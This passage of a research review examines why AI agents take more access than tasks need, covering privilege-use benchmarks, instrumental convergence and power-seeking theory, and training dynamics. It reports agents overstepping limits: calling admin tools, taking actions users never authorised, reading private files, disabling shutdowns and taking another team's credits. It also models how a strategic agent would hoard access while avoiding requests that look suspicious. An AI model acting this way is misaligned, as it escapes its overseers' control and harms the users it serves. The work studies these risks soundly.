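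The labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B. Every run of that model falls into one of four outcomes.

| What the model received | Powerful tool before trying every modest one | Powerful tool only after trying every modest one | Finished with modest tools alone | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Response-time labels | 42.5% | 36.2% | 19.5% | 1.8% |
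| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Least-privilege instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| Privilege labels and instruction | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |

Privilege labels cut violations by 19.3 percentage points, or half. Response-time labels didn't significantly reduce violations on any of the eight models, and clearly increased them on Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-v3.2. So the reduction came from the information about privilege, and some of the original violations must have happened because the models lacked, or didn't use, information about how powerful the tools were.

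But the labels mostly delayed Qwen3.5-397B's use of powerful tools. The share of runs in which it used one at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one modest tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three modest tools, got an error from each and then used the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first modest tool, and the call worked. Three other models also mainly delayed their use of powerful tools when they had only the labels. Kimi K2.5 was the exception, since the share of tasks it finished with modest tools alone rose from 5.5% to 14.2%.

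The labels may not have given the models new information. One powerful tool in the benchmark was already described as writing directly to the employee database, "bypassing API validations and workflow triggers". In a side test on 100 scenarios, Parkinson and colleagues gave two small Qwen models a short note on each tool's effect. Violations fell by 6 points on one model and rose by 5 on the other, both within the margin of error of about 9 points. Numerical cost labels still reduced violations by 15 and 11 points when 30% of the numbers were random. These results suggest that the labels worked partly by making privilege a factor in the models' choices, and only partly by supplying missing information.

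The models may also not have known that the errors were temporary. An agent that has seen three tools fail might reasonably believe that all three are broken, and the privilege labels would not correct that belief. The instruction might, because it advises the agent to retry a failed tool or try others at the same level, as well as stating a preference for least privilege. Its success could therefore come from the preference or from the troubleshooting advice. An experimenter could separate the two by telling the model that errors are temporary without mentioning privilege. If the model then stopped using powerful tools, mistaken beliefs about the errors would explain most of the behaviour. If it kept using them, habit or eagerness to finish would be a more likely explanation.

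Habitual use of powerful tools is easiest to see in runs without errors. In those runs, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with a violation rate of 56.6% when the modest tools failed at first. The gap was even wider for Qwen3-30B, so for both models the reaction to failure was several times larger than any standing preference for powerful tools. That preference also seems easy to reduce, at least in Qwen3-30B, where the instruction lowered the rate from 6.1% to 0.4%. Parkinson and colleagues didn't run the error-free version on the five larger models.

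Models also differ in how persistently they try to finish a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each modest tool once, received three errors, then stopped and reported the problem, often adding that it had deliberately left the powerful tools alone. It finished only 19.9% of tasks. Llama-3.1-8B also had a low violation rate in this experiment, 12.9%, but that was because it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. Its rate in the original experiment was 55.9%, so an overseer shouldn't treat a rate measured in one setup as a fixed trait of the model.

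### Vague requests and convenient shortcuts

Agents can also be pushed towards broader access when no tool has failed. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in this situation, using "skills", which are written guides that tell an agent how to do one kind of work and what limits apply. In the first part, a model reads a request and picks one of 20 skills. In the second, it receives the full guide for a skill and picks tools from a list of about 60. It isn't shown privilege levels or told to prefer the least privilege.

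When a request made the necessary authority fairly clear, the models failed to pick a suitably narrow skill in 3.3% to 16.7% of cases. When the wording hinted at a wider scope than the task required, they failed in 75.3% to 87.3%. In the second part, the failure rate was 75.0% to 97.8% when a broader tool needed fewer details from the model, such as which folder or account to use. This resembles the furniture wholesaler's third week, when asking for the whole database was easier than finding out which table held the returns. An honest agent that picks too broad a tool has some excuse when the request is vague, but less when the request is clear and the broad tool only saves it from naming a folder.

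The models Li and colleagues tested leaned towards excess privilege, but they also often chose too few tools. Claude Opus 4.7 picked exactly the right tools in 26.1% of cases, went beyond them in 47.2% and gave no usable answer in 0.2%, which leaves 26.5% in which it picked too few. For Qwen 3.6-Max, the excess was 45.0% and the shortfall 28.9%. Li and colleagues don't count choosing too few tools as a failure, so their figures don't quite support their conclusion that the models' failures always go towards more privilege. Making many errors in both directions again points to poor judgement, as the AuthBench file policies did. The benchmark also counts any tool outside the reference set as excess, including a harmless one that the task didn't need.

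Even when the skill's guide spelled out the limits, failure rates ranged from 71.1% to 96.0% for requests close to a limit. Li and colleagues infer that models treat written limits as advice, and that something outside the model should enforce them. The models may also have misread where the limit fell, which is easy to do when a request is close to it. Outside enforcement is equally justified under either explanation.

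### Going beyond what the user authorised

An agent's permissions can also allow more than the user has authorised. A user who asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion has to give it access to the inbox, and that access may also let it delete emails. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases in which agents had overstepped their authorisation and expanded them into 286 simulated tasks. For each task, they specified which actions the user hadn't authorised but left those actions possible. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs.

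Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. Changing only the harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 13.5% in OpenAI's own harness to 18.9% in Anthropic's.

More reasoning barely changed the rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. This is evidence against haste as the main cause. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the task contained malicious instructions (17.6%). Models may have learned to recognise attacks, while an ordinary obstacle or a suggestive note in a file gives them no reason to be suspicious.

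Some overstepping looks more like aimless searching than eagerness to finish. In one task, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the computer's running processes, searched the user's home folder and read a private finance file, and it was still looking when it ran out of steps. An overseer who saw only the log might well suspect the agent of gathering information for later, but the search seems to have been aimless, because the model often explored like this at high reasoning effort. At that setting, it reached the step limit in 22% of its runs, and most of those ended with the task unfinished.

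Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, effort and subject area. Asking may keep agents within bounds, or agents may be more likely to ask when they are already being careful.

### Which models these rates describe

The four tests used different models and counted different things, so their rates can't be ranked against each other.

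| Test | Models | What counts | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPrivBench (Yang and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, GLM-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-v3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Grok 4.1 Fast, MiniMax-M2.7, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | A powerful tool while a modest one is untried | 2.6% to 64.9% |
| Rerun without labels (Parkinson and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-v3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B | The same | 1.5% to 63.4% |
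| FORTIS, choice of tools (Li and colleagues) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.6-Max, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Any tool outside the reference set | 43.8% to 61.2% |
| Unauthorised actions (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 | An action the user didn't authorise | 15.4% to 23.7% |

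Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since these tests, but those models won't necessarily show more restraint. In FORTIS, GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in every condition, while Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in most of them.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate in ToolPrivBench, at 2.6%, but it went beyond the reference tools in 56.0% of FORTIS cases. FORTIS's stricter scoring explains some of the gap, but the tools probably explain more. The powerful tools in ToolPrivBench often have names like "admin force entry", while many of those in FORTIS look like ordinary conveniences. A model can learn to avoid tools that sound drastic and still choose the broader of two that sound routine. To estimate how much excess access a particular agent will take, an overseer would have to test it with its own tools and harness, on its usual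 work.

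## What instrumental convergence predicts about requests for access

Such tests show how often an agent takes more access than it needs. An overseer who suspects an agent of gathering access for later use also has to know which requests such an agent would make and which it would skip. The instrumental convergence thesis offers some predictions, although it was developed with far more powerful systems in mind than a sales-report agent.

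### The argument from Omohundro and Bostrom

Stephen Omohundro made the argument for instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), as did Nick Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Tarsney (2025) summarises it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Some means help an agent achieve almost any final goal, which is a goal it values for its own sake. An agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips once someone has destroyed it, so it has a reason to survive whichever of these it wants to do. Resources, information and open options also help with almost any goal. An agent also has a reason to stop people changing its final goals, since a paperclip maker that came to dislike paperclips would make fewer of them. We can therefore predict that an agent will pursue these means without knowing its final goals, as long as it is reasonably good at choosing means to ends.

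Permissions fit this list well. Read access provides information, write access gives an agent more options, and a key with no expiry date helps it keep working. But the argument doesn't predict how much access an agent would seek or what it would give up to get it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom joined. The first is that certain things would help agents achieve many different goals, and the second is that many agents are likely to pursue those things. The second doesn't follow from the first, because an agent can have several goals. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Similarly, an agent might see a use for the staff calendars but not ask for access, because it also aims to stay within its instructions.

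### Measuring power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, stated the argument mathematically. They describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states and actions that move the agent between them, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function *R* represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, so a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ<sup>*t*</sup>.

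Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state *s* and a reward function *R*, let *V<sub>R</sub>*(*s*, γ) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect starting from *s*. Then

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V<sub>R</sub>*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)],

where E means the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. In words, POWER is how well the agent could do from here on, averaged over the goals it might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer influence. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

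Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If an agent can never leave its state, as after a shutdown, its POWER is 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its POWER is 2/3. With *k* states to choose from, its POWER is *k*/(*k* + 1), so the second state adds 1/6 but the tenth adds less than 1/100. If each permission opened up one new state like this, an agent would gain much more from its second permission than from its fortieth. Real permissions vary more in value, since one table may hold the payroll and another a list of discontinued products.

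### What the theorem on optimal policies assumes

Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, it is optimal to take actions that keep more options open. One action keeps more options open than another if the futures it makes possible include a copy of the other action's futures, once some states have swapped labels. "Most" means that, if any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the action with more options as favour the one with fewer. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), strengthens the result for one small example, showing that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the shuffled versions, up from the half guaranteed by the original result.

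The theorem applies to a finite set of states and to an agent that follows an optimal policy, one that always makes the best choice for its reward function. The language models in today's agents make many mistakes, and nobody knows whether any simple reward function describes their goals. Turner and colleagues left the policies that real systems learn for later work, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), discusses them in a separate chapter.

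Two further conditions matter for permissions. The first is that future rewards must carry some weight. If the discount factor γ is 0 and every state's reward comes from the same random distribution, an optimal agent moves to the highest-reward state it can reach in one step and has no tendency to keep options open.

The second condition in Thorstad's statement of the theorem is that the agent can't reach the same options in another way. This condition often fails for permissions, because an agent that doesn't ask for the staff calendars today can ask tomorrow. Turner and colleagues show separately that if an agent can always move between two states in one step, in either direction, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, that is at most 0.1 when γ is 0.9 and 0.01 when γ is 0.99. So if an overseer always grants a permission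 promptly and the agent can always hand it back, holding the permission is worth little more than being able to ask for it. An agent that plans ahead has more reason to hoard access where approvals are slow or uncertain.

### A simple rule for when to ask

The theorem leaves out the cost of asking and the number of tasks still to come. A simple rule can include both. Let *g* be what a permission adds to the present task, *v* what it adds to each of *n* later tasks, and *c* the cost of asking, which might include delay, a fee or unwelcome attention. The agent asks if

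*g* + *v*(γ + γ² + … + γ<sup>*n*</sup>) > *c*.

Suppose the permission adds nothing to the present task and 0.2 to each later one, requesting it subtracts 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. With ten later tasks, the total gain is 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰) = 1.17, so the agent asks. With five, the gain is 0.74 and it doesn't. The request is worthwhile only if there are at least eight later tasks. The table below changes one detail at a time.

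| Situation | Total gain | Does the agent ask at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten later tasks | 1.17 | Yes |
| Five later tasks | 0.74 | No |
| Ten later tasks, but the permission expires after three | 0.49 | No |
| Ten later tasks, each with a 50% chance of needing the permission | 0.59 | No |
| Ten later tasks, with a 10% chance before each one that someone revokes the permission | 0.75 | No |
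| Five later tasks, then five on another project where the permission still works | 1.17 | Yes |

An agent that is strategically accumulating access should therefore prefer access that lasts, is useful for many kinds of work, and can be taken to another project or account. It should also ask for access less often when it knows that its work or its access is about to end. But if the access is transferable, as in the last row, the end of one project may have little effect on how often it asks.

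These predictions concern requests that can't help with the present task. If a permission adds 1.5 to the present task, the agent will ask for it even if there are no later tasks, so the request isn't evidence about its plans. Most of the wholesaler's requests had some immediate use, which is one reason they are hard to interpret.

The penalty for asking also has to be high enough to deter the agent some of the time. If the penalty is 0.1, a single later task justifies the request, because it adds 0.18. The agent would then ask as readily with two tasks left as with two hundred, and its behaviour would change only at the end. Since Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they see, the penalty may often be this low.

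If the main deterrent is the risk of getting caught, the prediction about remaining work can fail. Suppose each later task is worth 1 to the agent without the permission and 1.2 with it, and that asking has a probability *p* of leading the overseer to shut the agent down. Ignoring other drawbacks, asking is worthwhile only if 1.2 × (1 − *p*) > 1, so *p* must be below one in six. The number of later tasks doesn't affect this threshold, because having more of them increases the gain from the permission and the loss from shutdown in the same proportion. Such an agent would avoid suspicious requests however long it expected to work, and would concentrate on those that looked routine.

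### Tarsney on what can be predicted without knowing the goal

Tarsney tests how much of the argument holds if an observer knows almost nothing about an agent's goals. In this model, a position gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from, and each lottery assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. The agent's goals are random in that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it favours. It chooses the lottery with the highest expected value according to those goals.

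In the simplest case, one position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the more powerful position widens the agent's choices in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept a small enough risk to get there.

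A permission that an agent can gain without giving anything up closely fits the simplest case. An agent that can read one more table can still do everything it could do before, by ignoring the table. Tarsney makes the same point about information, which can't reduce an agent's choices if the agent gives up nothing to get it. So the thesis is fairly well supported when it predicts that an agent planning for later would accept such access. It is much less helpful when the agent has to give something up, as it does in most real choices.

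Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two powers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it give any one outcome a probability of 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is content with any outcome except one disaster prefers the first power, because it guarantees an acceptable outcome, while the second gives only an 11/12 chance of one. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second power, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9.

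Permissions present the same difficulty. Of the two Google permissions that Xu found sufficient for reading a BigQuery project's details, one allows more changes and the other reaches more services. An agent that wanted to alter records would prefer the first, and one that wanted to learn about the company would probably prefer the second. An overseer who didn't know the agent's goal couldn't tell which request was power-seeking.

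Tarsney concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but may predict little unless we know an agent's final goals. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome it liked. Most agents would seek such power unless they were already doing very well or would lose too much by trying. Few requests for access would give an agent anything close to that much power. Within a single company's systems, the closest is probably the right to grant permissions, because whoever holds it can obtain most other permissions. An overseer can therefore be more confident that a strategic agent would want that right than that it would want access to any particular database table.

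Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI agents have random goals. Training might produce agents that dislike seeking power, and these agents might turn down even useful access.

### Thorstad's objections and some replies

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but argues that neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorem establishes the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

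The theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but the supposed danger is that agents will take resources from everybody else. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the first leads to the second. Keeping options open doesn't obviously require disempowering people, and may even be a reason not to, since an agent that did so would have fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad also objects to counting options, using the example of a place called Dreamland added to the agent's world. Dreamland has a huge number of connected states in which the agent only does harmless things such as counting sheep, and the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that for most reward functions, entering it is at least as likely to be optimal as going anywhere else. Accepting this would mean that adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make agents safe. The natural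 reply is that a sensible agent would see Dreamland's states as much the same. But it might also see little difference between Dreamland and a single shutdown state, in which case the number of states no longer shows that the agent would avoid shutdown.

This objection matters to an overseer who counts permissions. A thousand empty folders give an agent more options than one payroll file, but an agent with a purpose would be unlikely to prefer them. The overseer could count only access that makes a real difference to what the agent could achieve, but that requires judging what the agent might want, and the theorem was meant to make that judgement unnecessary.

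Thorstad's third objection concerns the shuffling of rewards. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most shuffled versions of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The shuffled versions matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad compares this with a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Listing more crimes the person could commit doesn't make any of them more likely.

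This seems right about catastrophic goals, but an agent doesn't need strange goals to benefit from a small permission. The wholesaler's agent might want exactly what the sales team wants, a good report every Monday, and still find a key with no expiry date useful. In Thorstad's comparison, most people happily take a salary and very few rob banks. Many requests for access resemble the salary, because they take little effort and harm nobody directly. So Thorstad's case against the strong thesis leaves the weak one largely intact for everyday permissions. It also gives an overseer a reason not to treat a forgotten calendar permission as the first step towards a takeover.

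Thorstad replies to the informal argument by appealing to the good judgement of language models. Writers on AI risk often imagine a system that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused for the right moral reasons. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it will do during a task. The much newer agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of runs, though they could presumably have explained why they shouldn't. Later models may also behave differently from current ones. evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about later ones.

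Tarsney gives the best formal reply to Thorstad, with results that don't depend on Turner's model of an agent collecting rewards over time. The results also explain why an agent might give something up to gain power. But Tarsney claims only a partial defence of one premise, and takes no firm position on whether AI agents will have dangerous goals. Neither author has shown what goals an actual agent is likely to have. Those goals depend on how the agent was trained, and training can make an agent seek access even when access serves none of its goals.

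### How training can produce a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scorer grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more common. Suppose a model uses broad access in 10% of its attempts and finishes the task in 90% of those, but in only 70% of the rest. If the scorer rewards finishing, training will favour broad access, even if the model does no reasoning about what else the access could do.

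*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a formula from population genetics to predict how quickly this happens. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, its log-odds (the logarithm of π/(1 − π)) grow at a rate of about

2κη × *g* × π(1 − π),

where κη is a constant that reflects how fast the model learns and *g* is now the behaviour's advantage in score. Growth is fastest when half of the attempts show the behaviour. At 10%, π(1 − π) is 0.09, and at 0.1% it is about 0.001, so the rarer habit starts spreading about 90 times more slowly. A behaviour that never appears can't spread at all. The Beam team fitted the constant to a single training run and compared the formula's predictions with results from 318 runs. They found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning was informative, but that they could predict changes better by also considering its advantage in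 score.

Training can reinforce broad access even when the access doesn't cause the success. For example, a model might reason most carefully in the same attempts in which it looks through the whole database. Training would then reinforce both behaviours, though only the reasoning helped. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this effect and tracks it inside a model learning to solve school maths problems. The direction in which training pushed an internal feature was associated with whether that feature initially accompanied correct or wrong answers. The size of the change varied between features.

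Some ways of scoring agents during training can make a habit of overreach more likely. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers training environments in which an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task. The scorer rewards completion even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop. An agent that takes administrator rights to fix a report gets the same score as one that retries the ordinary tool, and a better score than one that stops to ask.

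An agent could also come to value access for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will help them get it. If graders give an agent extra credit for securing its permissions early, because well-prepared agents usually do better, they may train it to collect permissions. Thorstad describes an older experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An overseer who saw the keys might suspect a long-term plan, although the agent had no further use for them.

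Thorstad doubts that modern language models would make such a crude mistake, because they can easily explain what keys are for. But Yang and colleagues' results suggest that models still have similar, subtler habits. For example, a small model called an administrator's override before anything had gone wrong.

However, training could produce a plan to use access later rather than a habit of choosing broad tools. If one copy of a model chooses a broad tool by reflex and another chooses it after reasoning that the access will be useful later, both get the same reward for finishing the task. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes this point about reinforcement learning in general, and adds that strategies that happen to appear early can come to dominate. Short training tasks favour a habit in one respect, because using the access later wouldn't raise the model's score. Planning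 would also require the model to already have later aims.

The range of training tasks may affect which of the two becomes common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six colleagues, introduces "trait selection decomposition", a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. According to its framework, more varied training with the same amount of computing power favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. If so, a model trained on a narrow set of tasks might learn to use one particular administrator's tool, while a model trained on thousands of different tasks would be more likely to learn a general strategy. Both "get broad access first" and "work out what the scorer rewards" are general enough to spread in this way,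 and neither requires the model to have goals that extend beyond the end of the task.

The same process can also encourage restraint. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained models on realistic situations that rewarded traits such as risk awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), to see whether good behaviour would carry over to other situations. An agent that rarely asks for access may also be acting from a learned habit.

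An agent that requests access out of habit should respond differently to a change in its situation than one that requests access as part of a plan. The table gives the simplest predictions for an agent that understands the change and for which asking has a real downside.

| Change | Learned habit | Task-bound overreach | Strategic accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that this is its last task | Little change | Little change | Fewer requests |
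| Permissions will expire when the task ends | Little change | Little change | Fewer requests |
| Broader access can't help with the present task | May still ask | Stops asking | Asks if later use justifies the cost |
| The narrow tool works without trouble | May still use the broad one | Uses the narrow one | Asks for broad access if it will last |

Incidental accretion through human neglect doesn't belong in the table, because it doesn't depend on what the agent knows.

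Habit can also produce requests that look planned. If a company trains its agent on long projects, in which access obtained at the beginning is often useful near the end, the agent may learn to ask for a lot at the start of any project that looks long and for little near the end. Its requests would then fall over the project just as the rule predicts, even though it had never worked out what the access was worth. To distinguish habit from planning, an experimenter would need a situation that the training didn't cover, such as a long project whose permissions all expire tonight. An agent acting from habit would probably ask as usual, while one that plans would see that the access was no longer worth requesting.

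## Controlled tests of why agents take extra access

An experimenter can repeat a task many times and change one detail to see how the agent's behavior changes, which is rarely possible for someone overseeing a working agent. If the agent stops asking for access when that access no longer serves a particular use, that use was probably a reason for the request.

### Would the agent still ask if the outcome were certain?

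In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an agent as intending to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were about to fall off a cliff anyway.

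The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would not resist if nobody could switch it off.

Applying the definition directly requires knowing what the agent believes and wants. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which observers fix an outcome so that the agent can't affect it, then see whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent makes the best choice in every altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Language models don't fully meet those conditions, so a change in behaviour is evidence of intention rather than proof.

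In week 8 of the earlier example, the wholesaler's agent asked for a key with no expiry date. The database engineer could guarantee Monday's report by promising to renew the old key in time, or guarantee later access by promising to supply whatever any later task needs as soon as it needs it. The table shows what an agent would do after each promise if it asks whenever its total gain exceeds a threshold of 1.

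| Gain for Monday's report | Gain for later tasks | Monday's report is certain | Later access is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | Stops asking | Still asks |
| 0 | 1.5 | Still asks | Stops asking |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Stops asking | Stops asking |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | Still asks | Still asks |

An agent that gains 0.6 from each use asks for access only when it has both reasons. If an engineer made only Monday's report certain, the agent would stop asking, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that later use had played no part. For an agent that gains 1.2 from each use, either reason is enough, so it keeps asking after either promise alone. An agent with a fixed habit would do the same. The engineer could tell these two agents apart by making both promises at once, because only the agent with the habit would then keep asking.

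Ward and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that failed such a test. It had trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin in front of it, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

The test can also mislead when the added statement carries unintended information. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm, but a naive reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user about explosives. Similarly, if the engineer promises an agent that Monday's report is safe whatever happens, the agent may infer that the report doesn't matter much, or that somebody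 is watching.

### Looking for unneeded power in system administration

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked more directly for agents that did more than their tasks required. They put each of seven models in charge of a Linux machine. In each run, the model was given ten tasks on the same machine and in the same conversation, with up to 25 turns per task, and could see the names of the tasks to come. An AI judge checked the model's commands and stated thoughts for five kinds of power-seeking: self-preservation, increased autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment and concealment.

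The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, or 1.82%. Human annotators thought 11 of the 51 were benign. To correct for the judge's errors, Azarm and colleagues used the formula

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1),

where *p* is the share of tasks the judge flagged, *q*₀ is the share of benign tasks it correctly passed, and *q*₁ is the share of power-seeking tasks it caught. They put *q*₀ at 0.996 and *q*₁ at 1, which gives a corrected rate of 1.43% overall. By model, the corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok-4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

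The weak point is *q*₁. The annotators read 51 randomly chosen tasks that the judge had passed and agreed with the judge on all of them. They then read some more, found no misses, and assumed that the rest of the 2,749 were benign too. But finding no misses in 51 tasks is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. That would be roughly 160 tasks, three times as many as the judge flagged. The later checks lower this maximum but don't rule out misses. The judge did flag all 40 runs in which Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and expand its role, but unprompted cases may be less obvious.

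Some of the behaviour the judge flagged seems to have been confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro often treated the list of upcoming tasks as permission to start on them, and guessed what they involved from their names. In one run it finished summarising a log, then installed two programs and wrote a script for a data-processing job that nobody had given it. The judge gave this the maximum score for modifying the environment. Azarm and colleagues say that Gemini's rates would have been lower if they had counted hallucination separately.

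A more serious limit for the question of permissions is that the judge was tuned not to flag unneeded privilege escalation if it was standard practice, such as running a command with administrator rights through "sudo". Models also switched on remote login for the administrator account and gave restricted users full command-line access. The 1.82% leaves out much of the routine excess access, which could still come from habit or overreach, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents take more access than they need.

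In some runs, the experiment's instructions also included a threat to terminate the model if its pass rate ended below 70%, and in some they included a warning that people would check its work for shortcuts. With the threat alone, 1.00% of tasks were flagged, compared with 2.00% with neither the threat nor the warning. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by returning to earlier tasks to raise its score, but it said so openly and never increased its privileges. It was pursuing a goal beyond the current task, though it may have read the 70% as the standard its users expected.

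Difficulty mattered more. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, but only 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. This could mean that agents take extra access when they get stuck, but longer runs also give a model more chances to hallucinate and the judge more commands to flag.

### Blocking the official route

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came closer to Ward's test, using seven office-like tasks that each had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running on a tight budget and could either request more money or take credits from another team. In another, it could submit a computing job under its assigned account or borrow a more powerful one. Other shortcuts included overriding a maintenance control, disabling a scheduled shutdown, and leaving hidden notes for future sessions.

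Ten models each attempted eight versions of each task three times, for 1,680 runs. Software checked the state of the machine afterwards to see whether the agent had used the shortcut, so the score didn't depend on how the agent explained itself. After correcting two cases by hand, the researchers counted 86 runs (5.1%) in which the agent had used the shortcut. They report the counts for the ordinary version and the version with the official route blocked. The other counts in the table are calculated from the total and the differences they report.

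| Version of the tasks | Is the shortcut allowed? | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 4 |
| The agent is under observation | No | 6 |
| The policy is vague | Unclear | 14 |
| The stakes are critical | No | 4 |
| The stakes are critical, with existential framing | No | 3 |
| The shortcut is allowed and useful | Yes | 17 |
| The shortcut is allowed but useless | Yes | 1 |
| The official route is blocked | No | 37 |

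Most agents leave the shortcut alone when the official route can finish the job. When it can't, shortcuts become about nine times as common, rising from 4 to 37. By the same reasoning as in the example of Alice and her plants, agents probably took most of these shortcuts to finish the job. An agent that wanted another team's credits or a more powerful account for its own later purposes would also have had a reason to take them when the official route worked.

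Agents took no shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, even with the official route blocked. In one budget task, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still 500 credits short and left the job unfinished. With the same shortfall, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and said the finance department would sort it out later. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the size of the effect is specific to their tasks, because blocking the route also changed the abilities an agent needed to get around it.

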